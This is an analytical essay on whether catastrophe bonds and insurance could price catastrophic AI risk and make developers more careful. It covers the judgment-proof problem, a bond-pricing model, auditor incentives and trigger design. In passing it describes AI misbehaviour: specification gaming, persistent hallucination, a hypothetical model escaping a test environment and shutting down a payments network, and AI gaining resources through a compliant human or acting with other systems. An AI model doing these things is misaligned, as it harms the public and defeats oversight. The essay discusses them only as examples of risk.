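# Can Financial Markets Price Catastrophic AI Risk and Discourage Reckless Development?

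## How a catastrophe bond works and why it has been proposed for AI

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose buyers lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens, and that money is used to cover losses from the disaster. Insurers and governments have sold such bonds since the 1990s, mostly against hurricanes and earthquakes. Since 2025, several authors have suggested extending the idea to artificial intelligence. In an AI catastrophe bond, the defined disaster would be harm from an AI system, and the seller would be the company that develops the system. The bond would provide a fund for victims. It would also put a price on the risk, because investors would demand a higher return from a developer whose systems looked dangerous. The extra cost would give that developer a reason to be careful. But even if investors priced the risk well, developers might ignore the price.

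### Why a developer may take too little care

The first developer to release a much better AI system stands to win customers, capital and perhaps geopolitical influence. If the system then helps someone release a virus or shut down a power grid, most of the harm falls on people who had no say. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes a race in which each company cuts corners because it cannot trust its rivals to hold back, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

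Lawsuits ought to correct some of this, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it. But no company can pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it is legally liable for. The problem is that such a party has too little reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and each year runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by only $100 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances would skip it. The $500 billion figure is plausible,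 since it falls between two estimates Friedman cites, $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

Compulsory insurance is a standard remedy when companies are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a premium that reflects the risk makes a company pay a little every year, in advance, for a disaster it could never pay for afterwards. The paper adds that the law has to require the cover, because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it will not have to pay.

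Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory cover tends to make policyholders more careful when insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful when insurers cannot. Friedman points out that a judgment-proof company, one that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, is already in a similar position because the public bears the remaining loss without receiving a premium.

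AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), the most direct case for AI catastrophe bonds, gives two reasons not to rely on ordinary insurance. Insurers set prices using a stable record of past damage, which AI doesn't have. An AI catastrophe could also cost more than any single insurer holds, and could strain even reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) reports that Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, did $27 billion of damage and led to the failure of eight insurance companies. Reinsurance became scarce, so the industry developed the catastrophe bond to raise money from the much larger pool that pension funds, hedge funds and other investors manage.

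### Following the money

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $100 million of protection against a major hurricane for three years. The figures are again invented, but the arrangement is the standard one that *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) describes.

The insurer, called the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity whose assets are out of creditors' reach if the insurer goes bankrupt. The vehicle sells $100 million of bonds and puts the cash into safe assets such as US Treasury bills, which serve as collateral. Every year the insurer pays the vehicle a coupon of 6%, or $6 million, which works like an insurance premium. The vehicle passes the coupon on to the investors, along with the interest on the collateral.

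The contract contains a trigger, the condition that decides whether investors lose money. If no hurricane meets the trigger within three years, the vehicle returns the $100 million, and the investors have earned $18 million more than Treasury bills would have paid. If one does, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral to the insurer, and the investors lose that amount.

Investors put up the cash on the first day, so there is no doubt about whether they can pay later. In an AI version, victims' compensation, up to the size of the bond, would not depend on the developer surviving the disaster. However, the collateral must be sound. Lehman Brothers was a counterparty in some major deals when it collapsed in September 2008, and sales of new catastrophe bonds stopped until January 2009, according to the Chicago Fed. Investors returned after sponsors adopted safer structures, which typically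 held the collateral in Treasury money market funds.

### What the protection costs

Before the sale, a specialist modelling firm estimates how likely the trigger is. Suppose it estimates that a qualifying hurricane has a 1 in 50 chance of occurring each year, and that investors would lose the whole principal if one did. The expected loss, which is the share of principal investors would lose per year on average, is then 2%, or $2 million.

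The spread is the extra yield that a risky bond pays over a safe bond of the same maturity. Here it is 6 percentage points, because investors receive the coupon on top of the safe rate earned by the collateral. The risk multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss. In this case it is 3, so the insurer pays three dollars for every dollar that investors expect to lose. The surplus compensates investors for the risk of losing everything at once and the risk that the model is wrong.

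A recent real bond is much the same. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a bond, issued by the World Bank, that provides $200 million of hurricane cover over four years. The modeller estimated the annual chance of any payout at 3.86% and of a total loss at 1.08%. The expected loss, which includes partial payouts, was 2.48%. Investors receive a margin of 6.75%, so the risk multiple is about 2.7.

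According to the AI Frontiers essay, multiples in this market have historically ranged from roughly 2 to 5, with the higher figures for new or poorly modelled risks. The essay defines the multiple differently when it calculates a price for AI. There, the coupon equals the expected loss plus the expected loss times the multiple, so the Florida bond would have a multiple of 2 instead of 3.

### Choosing a trigger

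Sponsors mostly choose among three kinds of trigger. An indemnity trigger is based on the sponsor's actual losses, a parametric trigger on a physical measurement such as wind speed or air pressure, and an industry-loss trigger on all insurers' combined losses from a disaster.

Indemnity triggers are accurate but slow, because someone has to add up and verify the claims. The Chicago Fed found in 2018 that bonds with these triggers took two to three years on average to pay out, compared with about three months for parametric and industry-loss bonds. Indemnity triggers also create moral hazard. Braun and Kousky note that an insurer with this kind of cover may relax its standards for writing policies and handling claims, which outsiders will find hard to see.

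A parametric trigger avoids both problems, but the payout may not match the sponsor's actual loss, a mismatch known as basis risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society recounts that Jamaica's earlier $150 million bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, despite heavy damage, because the storm's air pressure did not meet the threshold. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Hurricane Beryl* puts that damage at 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP and says the bond narrowly missed a payout of $45 million, though several of the government's other disaster funds did pay. Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and nine days after landfall the calculation agent confirmed that Jamaica would get the full $150 million.

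Industry-loss triggers fall somewhere in between, and the payout can depend on a technical classification. Mariah Re, a $100 million bond from 2010, covered an American insurer against tornadoes and severe thunderstorms once industry losses passed $825 million. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, the modelling firm's estimate of industry losses reached $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. In November the firm reclassified one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro", which raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and investors lost the full $100 million.

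AI Frontiers applies the same three options to AI. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but could leave victims waiting for years. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount without human direction, but this requires knowing which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. Or it could pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over whose system was to blame but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. The essay leans towards a mixture, in which the money goes into escrow after a technical failure and is released after a court ruling.

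A parametric trigger prevents moral hazard in a hurricane bond because no insurer can influence the wind. But an AI developer can influence whether its own system causes a disaster, whichever trigger the contract uses. Since the trigger alone cannot keep a developer careful after it has passed the loss to investors, the bond's price has to do so.

### Two routes from investors to developers

Investors' fears could affect an AI developer even without a catastrophe bond. If shareholders and lenders think a company might cause a catastrophe and be ruined by it, they may pay less for its shares and charge more for its loans. That would raise its cost of capital, the return it must offer to raise money. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) counts such investor scrutiny among the ways markets can govern AI. Such scrutiny became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic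 prepared to list its shares. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* that the company's prospectus describes potential risks bigger than the insurance industry.

The drawback is that a share price mixes the danger with everything else about the company, including the profits it might make by moving fast. Tomei and colleagues write the value of an AI investment to an investor as

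RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the variability of that return and λ the investor's dislike of variability. They note that E(X) is a private return, which leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake, so damage beyond the company's ability to pay barely enters the sum. The judgment-proof problem passes straight through to the share price.

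Buyers of a dedicated catastrophe bond get no share of the developer's profits and lose money only if the bond's trigger is met, so the coupon should depend mainly on how likely that is. However, the coupon applies only to the bond's principal, while the cost of capital applies to all the money the company raises.

Even the bond's price would reflect more than the risk of a disaster. Hurricane bonds appeal to investors largely because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. AI Frontiers concedes that a disaster large enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also drag down AI shares, so buyers would lose on both at once and might want extra pay for that risk. The essay suggests that they hedge by betting against technology stocks.

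### The chain the proposal depends on

For catastrophe bonds to make AI development safer, five steps have to happen in order, and any of them can fail: investors perceive the risk, the price reflects it, the developer pays that price, the developer changes course, and the price then falls.

The obvious worry is whether investors can perceive AI risk accurately. Records of extreme storms are thin, as they are for AI catastrophes, but hurricane modellers can also use the science of storms and data about the buildings in their path, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

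Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to the danger. The market for hurricane bonds shut for months after Lehman failed, even though the risk of hurricanes had not risen. AI Frontiers argues that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. That may be true, but buyers might also refuse an AI bond because they could not tell a careful developer from a reckless one, in which case the price would penalize both equally.

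Someone also has to pay for the bond, though not necessarily the party at risk. Donors covered the whole cost of Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, in 2021. A judgment-proof developer has little reason to pay voluntarily. According to AI Frontiers, some developers would want protection against lawsuits, and regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence, as they do with liability cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. With such a requirement, much of the effect that the proposal attributes to the market would come from the law.

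A developer that pays the coupon may treat it as another running cost and carry on as before if being first is worth more. A developer that becomes safer will see its price fall only if investors can tell, which is Shavell's condition about observing care. Catastrophe bonds also run for about three years on average and lock in the sponsor's price for that time, so a developer that became safer in the first year might wait two more years for a lower price. The AI Frontiers design would therefore tie the coupon to an independent safety index.

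### Whether anyone has issued one

As of early December 2026, no AI catastrophe bond was known to have been sold. The January 2026 AI Frontiers essay was a proposal, and the AI risk bond, another version from the same year, is also a proposal.

The closest existing instrument is the cyber catastrophe bond, which covers insurers against very large losses from cyberattacks. In July 2026, the investment manager Man Group argued that these bonds could withstand the turbulence around Claude Mythos, Anthropic's advanced cybersecurity model (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Such a bond might well cover an attack that used an AI system, but its sponsor is an insurer, so the developer would pay no more for having built the system carelessly.

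Other recent products insure the equipment that AI runs on. In November, the underwriter Arbol launched insurance on the resale value of AI chips (Willard, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*). *AI to drive catastrophe bond expansion, including into data centre risks* (Willard, 2026) reports a fund manager's forecast that catastrophe bonds will spread to data centres. Such cover protects whoever has money invested in the equipment.

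## An economic model of how investors would price an AI risk bond

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) uses a small economic model to work out what return investors would demand for carrying a developer's risk. In the model, investors who believe a system is dangerous charge more to cover it. The paper concludes that markets can "autonomously govern AI risks" if someone structures them to price the unknown. However, the model does not show that the higher charge would make the developer more careful, because the developer makes no decisions in it.

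The AI risk bond is a catastrophe bond whose principal sits in escrow for the victims. The proposal covers misbehaviour by present-day systems and sets aside the debate about extinction. It defines "rogue behavior" as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that does harm or materially misleads people. Examples include specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole to satisfy the letter of its instructions, and sustained hallucination, in which it keeps giving confident wrong answers where accuracy matters. In one case the proposal cites, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay a man R$20,000 (about $4,000) after its Gemini model wrongly named him as the owner of a betting site.

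Errors like that are common and usually cause small losses. Investors in the model refuse to cover anything likely, so a bond against these errors would need a trigger that only a very large accumulation of cases, or one unusually bad case, could meet.

### The investor's choice

The model covers a single period. An AI system has some overall impact on the world, Z, which is positive if the system does good and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows Z in advance, but investors believe that it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. Its centre is μ, the impact they expect, and its width depends on s, the scale. The bond's trigger is a negative number, τ. If Z turns out to be τ or lower, investors lose everything. The chance of that is

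p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The exponent (μ − τ)/s is the distance from the expected impact to the trigger, measured in units of s.

A representative investor has one unit of capital and puts all of it into either a safe asset or the bond. The safe asset returns r, so r = 1.05 means she gets her money back with 5% interest. The bond returns R if the trigger is not met and nothing if it is. Her satisfaction with a final wealth of w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures her dislike of risk. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last, and the total never exceeds 1.

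If the bond offered more expected satisfaction than the safe asset, investors would rush to buy it, which would push its price up and its return down. They stop when the two are equally attractive:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

On the left is the chance of being repaid multiplied by the satisfaction of being repaid; losing everything gives a satisfaction of zero. Solving for the spread gives

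R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p·e^(ar))]

With a = 1 and r = 1.05, the spread rises much faster than the danger. A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average outcome, would ask for a considerably lower return, R = r/(1 − p).

| Chance of losing everything (p) | Spread with a = 1 (percentage points) | Spread for a risk-neutral investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
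| 5% | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 23.1 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 62.4 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 159.0 | 45.0 |

The formula has a solution only while p is below e^(−ar), which is 35% here. Above that, no return is high enough, because investors' utility has an upper bound and no payoff can make up for the chance of ruin. Papyshev and colleagues express the same limit as a condition on the trigger, which must be unlikely enough for anyone to buy the bond. The limit falls as investors become more risk-averse, and with a = 2 it is 12%. The AI Frontiers essay suggested reading an unsold bond as a sign of high risk, but in this model it could just as well be a sign of strong risk aversion.

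The spreads in the table are illustrations, since nobody has measured the parameter a for buyers of such a bond. The table also assumes that the investor puts all her capital into one bond, which is unusual. If she put in a tenth and left the rest in the safe asset, she would ask for a spread of only 2.3 points at a 2% risk, almost the risk-neutral figure. Real catastrophe bonds pay more than that, even though their buyers diversify. Jamaica's 2026 bond pays 6.75 points, while the model gives 4.8 points for an all-or-nothing bond with the same expected loss, even when the investor puts all her capital into it.

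Part of the gap probably reflects doubt about the estimate of p, which the model doesn't price. In the model, an investor who is sure that p is 2% demands the same return as one who thinks it equally likely to be zero or 4%, because only the average matters. Real investors demand a higher return when they are unsure of the odds. With AI, that extra return could easily be the largest part of the price, and this kind of doubt is what "the unknown" would ordinarily mean.

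### Better expected impact and less uncertainty

Papyshev and colleagues derive two propositions. Proposition 1 is that R falls as μ rises, so a developer pays less when investors expect its system to do more good. For a system with μ = 0, s = 1 and a trigger at τ = −4, the chance of a payout is 1.8% and the spread is 3.5 percentage points. If the developer convinces investors that μ is 1, the chance falls to 0.7% and the spread to 1.3 percentage points.

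Proposition 2 is that R rises with s, the scale of investors' beliefs, whenever μ is above τ. Suppose investors know little about the same system and their beliefs have a scale of 1.5. They put the chance of a payout at 6.5% and demand a spread of 13.8 points. If better information narrows the scale to 1, the spread drops to 3.5 points, even though the expected impact has not changed. The narrower curve makes both very good and very bad outcomes less likely, but bondholders have no share in the good ones, so the change only benefits them.

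When μ is below τ, the effect reverses, because investors already expect a disaster and more certainty strengthens that expectation. The paper sets this case aside on the grounds that people would ban or boycott such a system. At the values used here, no bond would sell anyway, because p would be above 50%.

According to the paper, both propositions still hold if the distribution changes, but the size of the effects changes with it. Under the logistic curve, moving a remote trigger one more unit of s away divides the chance of a payout by about 2.7. If AI disasters have a fatter tail, as the losses from wars and pandemics do, that chance falls more slowly, and the model understates the risk of a payout at remote triggers.

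The paper interprets Proposition 2 to mean that a developer would pay a lower yield if it disclosed more or built a system whose workings people can interpret, because either would narrow investors' beliefs. This holds only if the disclosure leaves μ unchanged, and disclosures often contain bad news. For example, if a developer's frank account of its system's failures narrows s from 1.5 to 1 but lowers μ from 0 to −1.5, the chance of a payout rises from 6.5% to 7.6% and the spread rises from 13.8 to 16.5 points. That developer would have saved money by keeping quiet, unless investors took its silence as a bad sign or an auditor could reveal the failures.

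### The price as a record of beliefs

Every quantity in the formula that concerns the AI system is a belief. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge that even the developer does not know the true distribution of Z, and that the price depends on the distribution investors perceive. If investors think the chance of a disaster is 2% but it is really 10%, the developer pays 3.9 points instead of 23. The price would be the same whether investors based the 2% on careful study or on fashionable opinion.

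The proposal therefore depends on where investors get their beliefs. The authors do not expect investors to understand AI. Accredited auditors would examine the developer's risk management and the credibility of its trigger, then issue a standardised risk rating. Investors would compare the yields of bonds with different ratings. The authors point out that bond investors already rely on credit rating agencies in this way.

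Credit ratings are also a well-known example of such reliance going wrong. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford) describes how banks pooled loans and mortgages and sold claims on the pools, ranked by order of repayment. Investors regarded most of these securities as virtually risk-free, and the rating agencies certified them as such. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) showed that many of the securities would default only in severe economic conditions, when investors could least afford the loss. Ratings based on average losses did not capture this, so investors who relied on them accepted too low a return for the risk.

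The AI risk bond model has a similar gap, because in it the investor's other wealth stays the same when the trigger is met. If the disaster also wiped out other holdings worth half her stake in the bond, she would want 6.5 points at a 2% risk, not 3.9. A rating based only on the chance of a payout would not reflect the extra 2.6 points.

It is also unclear what an auditor would rate. Papyshev and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the auditor evaluates μ and s, but elsewhere they say that auditors cannot predict the unpredictable and would certify only that a developer uses state-of-the-art practices to understand and manage its risks. Such a certificate could help investors tell careful developers from careless ones. But to estimate p from it, investors would need to know how often developers with good practices cause disasters, and no such record exists.

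### Auditors whom the issuer pays

An auditor who depends on developers for work has a reason to please them. The proposal includes several safeguards against this. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Auditors could not sell consulting services to the developers they audit or take fees that depend on the result, and they would have to disclose their funding. An oversight board would send a random share of reports to other experts for review and punish auditors for bias or incompetence.

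Good experimental evidence supports rules of this kind, though it comes from a very different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit.

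The researchers randomly placed half of 473 factories under new rules. These factories had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, and an independent agency repeated a random 20% of their readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

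The result supports the general idea put forward by Papyshev and colleagues, since better auditing changed how the audited companies behaved. It also shows that modest safeguards may achieve little. Gujarat's old rules already limited an auditor to three consecutive years at a factory and threatened cheats with the loss of their licence, but auditors misreported anyway. The new rules came as a package, so Duflo and colleagues could not say which rule mattered most. One of the new rules, paying auditors from a central pool, is not among the safeguards that Papyshev and colleagues list.

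The random checks are harder to copy in AI audits, because a second auditor can repeat a test but cannot measure the chance of a rare disaster and compare it with the first auditor's estimate. With factory pollution, a second agency can return to the same chimney a week later and measure the same gas. The Gujarat regulator could also fine or close a factory, so an honest report could lead to something worse than a higher interest rate.

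The financial industry has resisted assigned auditors before. After the 2008 crisis, Congress considered the same remedy for credit ratings. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the law required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a neutral body would assign rating agencies to structured securities, and to adopt it unless the commission found a better alternative. According to the law firm Orrick, the commission recommended in its December 2012 report that the next step be a roundtable to discuss the findings. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

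AI auditing is now growing quickly without such rules. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) objects that the underlying White House accord, signed in September, does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter definitions, but the accord does omit them, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

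*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from January, would add public registers of conflicts and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also notes that many experts on the most advanced systems own shares in the companies that build them, a conflict that rotating the auditors would not remove. Even an honest auditor may lack the tools to evaluate these systems. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the science.

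### Triggers that the developer writes

Papyshev and colleagues would have each developer define its bond's trigger, the event that counts as a disaster, before selling the bond. They argue that outsiders cannot foresee every way an AI system might misbehave, so any official list of triggers would soon be out of date. If investors found a developer's trigger too lenient, too narrow or too vague, they would demand a higher yield or refuse to buy.

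This scheme would at least avoid a practical obstacle, because it doesn't require the whole industry to agree on one trigger. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may bear little relation to the losses insurers have to cover.

But the model contradicts the claim that investors would punish a narrow trigger. They would accept a lower yield, because they would think they were less likely to lose their money. For the system with μ = 0 and s = 1, moving the trigger from −4 to −6 cuts the spread from 3.5 points to about half a point. The system is just as dangerous, and the victims of a disaster of size 5 now get nothing from the bond. The paper itself recommends a conservative trigger because it keeps the premium reasonable. Vague wording, however,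 could make investors more uncertain and so raise the yield.

Because p depends only on (μ − τ)/s, two developers can pay the same yield even though one's system is much more dangerous. If μ is 0 for both, a developer with s = 1 and a trigger at −4 pays the same as one with s = 1.5 and a trigger at −6, since investors expect to lose their money 1.8% of the time in either case. But the second developer's system is 3.6 times as likely to do harm of size 4 or worse, and about seven times as likely to do harm of size 6 or worse. Anyone who compared the two yields without reading the contracts would conclude that the systems were equally safe.

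The proposed solution is for auditors to give a weak trigger a poor rating, which is supposed to make institutional investors demand a higher yield. That could happen if pension funds, for example, had rules against holding poorly rated bonds. But the rating would then have to measure something other than the investors' own chance of loss, such as how well the trigger protects the public. Investors who only wanted a good return would notice that a poorly rated bond with a remote trigger almost never loses money, and their buying would push the yield back down. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard for triggers, but the market would then no longer be governing AI risk autonomously.

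Sustainability-linked bonds, which companies have sold since 2018, offer some evidence about how companies behave when they write the terms themselves. The company picks a target, typically a cut in its greenhouse gas emissions, and pays a higher coupon if it misses. In *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024) used companies' past performance to estimate how likely they were to miss their targets. The average chance was between 14% and 39%, depending on the assumptions, so the researchers concluded that the targets were too easy. But they found no sign that investors mispriced the bonds, whose prices closely tracked the size of the penalty.

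Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that 36% of these bonds initially sold for more than they would have been worth even if the company were certain to pay the penalty. This is compatible with the finding of Feldhütter and colleagues, who studied later trading, because most of the overpricing disappeared within 20 days of the sale. But the company sells at the initial price, so that price is the one that affects its costs.

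AI risk bonds might well have weaker terms than these. Buyers of a sustainability-linked bond receive more money when the company misses its target, so they have a financial reason to want a demanding target. Buyers of an AI risk bond lose money when the trigger is met, so they would readily accept a trigger that is almost impossible to meet. A developer buying cover only because the law requires it would readily offer one. Future victims would want a broader trigger, but they have no part in the sale.

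### The developer's missing decision

Papyshev and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which careless developers pay more, so they take more care and then pay less. Their equations model only the bond's price. They hold μ and s fixed and leave out the developer's choice of how much to spend on safety, so the loop is an assumption added to the model, not a result of it.

A complete model would compare the cost of a precaution with the amount it saves the developer on the bond. Berrada and colleagues built such a model for sustainability-linked bonds, in which a company can make a costly effort to reach its target. They show that the company makes the effort only if the penalty is large enough relative to the cost. For an AI risk bond, the saving would be the reduction in the spread multiplied by the principal, so a small bond might not change a developer's decisions even if investors priced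 it accurately.

The evidence on whether the sustainability penalties work is mixed. Berrada and colleagues report that after companies sold these bonds, they cut their carbon intensity (emissions relative to revenue) about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies. But companies choose whether to issue such a bond, and those already planning deep cuts may be the most likely to issue one. The penalties are also tiny. Feldhütter and colleagues calculate that General Mills, the American food company, would have paid only 0.52% more in interest if it had missed the targets on both its sustainability-linked bond and a similar loan. They consider penalties of that size too small to have a material effect, which makes it harder to attribute the faster cuts to the penalties.

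The price would also respond slowly to changes in the developer's behavior. The abstract of the AI risk bond paper refers to "dynamically adjusting bond yields", but the model has only one period, and an ordinary catastrophe bond locks in the coupon until it matures. If the developer became reckless a month after the sale, the bond would lose value when investors found out, and they would bear the loss, not the developer.

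The authors also suggest that the threat of losing the principal encourages developers to be careful. However, the principal in the escrow account belongs to the investors, so the developer loses none of it when the trigger is met. This creates the ordinary moral hazard of insurance, because the money may pay part of a bill that the developer would otherwise face itself.

The bond also does not finance the developer, although the authors call R − r the developer's cost of capital and say that safer developers would get cheaper financing. The principal stays in escrow, where the developer cannot spend it on chips or staff. In the model, a developer with a $1 billion bond and a 2% chance of a payout would pay a premium of about $39 million a year and receive no money to invest. A dangerous developer could pay a high premium on its bond and still raise money for its next system on excellent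 terms from shareholders who expect it to win the race.

The authors ask why a developer should not simply set aside its own money, since investors in the bond have to put up the full amount in advance. An ordinary insurer can promise far more than it holds because its customers will not all claim at once, and the authors concede that a fully collateralized bond cannot do this. But they argue that pooling works poorly for rare and severe AI failures anyway, and that the bond guarantees the victims' money when an insurer might be insolvent.

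That is a fair argument for preferring the bond to an insurance policy, but not for preferring it to self-insurance. A developer that put $1 billion of its own money in escrow would give victims the same guarantee. It would also have a stronger reason to be careful than a premium provides, because it would lose the money if disaster struck.

A better defence of the bond is that some developers cannot spare the cash to insure themselves. At a 2% risk, self-insurance would cost a developer about 2.1 points a year in expected losses, against 3.9 points for the bond. But the developer would also give up whatever the money it set aside could have earned elsewhere. The bond would be cheaper if that return was more than about 1.8 points above the safe rate, and a fast-growing AI company would expect to earn far more than that. Full collateral is expensive for investors too, and *Underwriting the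 Agent Economy* (2026) cites this as the reason catastrophe bond coverage is so expensive. The same paper considers whether a bond market could combine scattered private information about AI's worst risks into a price, and concludes that the bonds cannot replace setting standards, underwriting and auditing.

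## A design that ties the coupon to a safety index, and how strong its incentive would be

Papyshev and colleagues wanted bond yields that adjust to a developer's conduct, but their model sets the price only once. In their January 2026 AI Frontiers essay, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose a way to keep adjusting it. Each developer would sponsor its own bond and pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge. The surcharge would rise or fall with the developer's score on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, so a developer whose standards declined would start paying more before the bond matured.

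Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston who studies liability for AI. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that specialises in measuring AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*. His company sells the kind of measurement such an index would need, so he stands to gain if these bonds become widely used.

### Who would run the index

Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating. It would publicly score a developer's safety practices and operational controls. They suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could assemble it from work already under way. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) have developed methods for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. A newer body, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on audits of the most advanced systems.

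Developers would have to publish technical and operational measures of risk and let outside auditors check them. Reti and Weil do not list the measures. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, later named several things an insurer can observe before any loss: the computing power used to train a model, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer has deployed it.

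The later essay also gives a strong reason not to let an industry consortium run the index. Certifiers tend to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. Weil would rather have insurers do the checking, because an insurer loses money when it is wrong. By the same logic, the bond's investors should choose and pay whoever runs the index. But investors would also be biased, since a harsher score would raise their coupon. It would probably be safer to make the index's operator accountable to both developers and investors than to either group alone.

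Even an honestly compiled index would be hard to check against real disasters. If five developers each ran a 2% risk of disaster every year, there would be one disaster a decade on average, and it would take far longer to learn whether the developers with good scores were safer. The index would therefore have to rely on smaller incidents and on tests, and a developer can sometimes improve those results without becoming less dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects complaints from critics of regulation by insurance, who point to insurers that encouraged their customers to tick boxes or hide information.

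The index would also take over part of the market's role in pricing risk. The contract has to fix in advance how much each change in the score adds to the coupon, and Reti and Weil leave that formula open. Once the bond is issued, the formula determines what the developer pays. If investors come to think the index is too lenient, they can sell the bond at a loss, but this doesn't change the developer's coupon. Their judgment affects the developer only at issuance, when they can demand a higher base rate, and again when the developer needs a new bond.

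### From a technical alarm to a court ruling

Reti and Weil's preferred trigger would have two stages, a technical failure and then a court ruling. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and shuts down a payments network. An agent named in the contract confirms that the failure fits the definition, and the collateral goes into escrow, so investors cannot get their principal back even if the bond matures. The victims then sue. If the court holds the developer liable, the victims receive the money. Otherwise, investors do.

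The first stage protects victims if the developer collapses before the trial, and the second protects investors from false alarms. However, victims still have to wait for the court, and so do investors, who would want to be paid for having their money locked up. A disaster that began without any of the listed failures would not trigger the first stage.

Writing that list is harder. One reader, commenting on the AI Frontiers essay's example of an AI system that gains access to too many resources, asked what would happen if a person who did whatever the AI wanted held the resources in a fund under their own name. The same reader asked about systems from several developers acting together, and about a person setting off a biological weapon that an AI had helped to obtain. Courts often divide blame among several parties, so such cases might be manageable at the second stage. But the agent at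 the first stage would have to decide quickly, relying on little besides the contract's wording.

A trigger is easier to define for natural disasters because their severity can be measured. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) proposes a trigger for German windstorms that estimates losses with a transparent formula. It needs neither the sponsor's own loss figures nor access to a commercial model, and it should have less basis risk than a trigger based only on the storm's strength. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that AI failures have no obvious scale of severity. The paper's candidate triggers are an outage, the rollback or suspension of a model, and a threshold for total claims. The outage, rollback and suspension triggers would not be met if a model kept running normally while it helped someone make a virus.

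Reti and Weil expect the first bonds to be small and custom-made, and experience in the market to show which triggers work. That is a reasonable way to start, although there will be few chances to test a trigger for rare disasters.

### What the cover would cost

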